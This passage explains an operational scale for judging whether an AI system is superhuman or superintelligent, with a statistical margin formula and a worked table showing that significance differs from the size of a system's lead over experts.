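The most direct test is to give the same tasks to the system and to a team of experts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a contest against tens of thousands of experts, which would be far too expensive to hold for every kind of task. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a version that examiners could run with smaller teams. The highest level on its scale is superintelligence.

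Chojecki sorts tasks into families, such as programming or planning, and scores the quality of each piece of work from 0 to 1. The system and the experts work under the same conditions. For each family, the superhuman margin is the average gap between them divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is:

m = (q_system − q_experts) / (s / √n)

Here q is the average quality, s is the standard deviation of the gaps on individual tasks, and n is the number of tasks. A family counts as superhuman if m reaches a threshold, and Chojecki suggests 2. If there were no real difference, a margin of 2 or more, or −2 or less, would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

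The system must pass in at least 95% of families. Chojecki's formal condition also requires it to pass in every family, which makes the 95% threshold redundant, as Chojecki acknowledges.

A large margin doesn't mean that the system is much better than the experts. The standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so even a tiny gap will pass if the examiner uses enough tasks:

| System | Experts | Standard deviation of gaps | Tasks | Margin | Passes? |
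|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 400 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 16 | 1.6 | No |

The first three rows describe the same system and experts. The system leads by 0.01 in each, but its margin rises from 0.5 to 10. In the last row, the lead is 20 times as large, but the system fails because 16 tasks are too few to rule out luck. The margin measures how sure we can be that the system is better, while Bostrom's "greatly" refers to how much better it is.

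An examiner could fix this by also requiring a minimum gap, such as 0.2. But if the experts already score 0.95, no system can lead them by more than 0.05. Somebody also has to score the work. A computer can score a mathematical proof, but people would probably judge a legal strategy or a new research direction, and they may not recognise work that is better than their own.

To reach Chojecki's highest level, a system must outperform experts, keep improving itself, find and use new tools, and do its work cheaply. A machine that surpassed every team of experts at every task but then stopped improving would not count as superintelligent on this scale.
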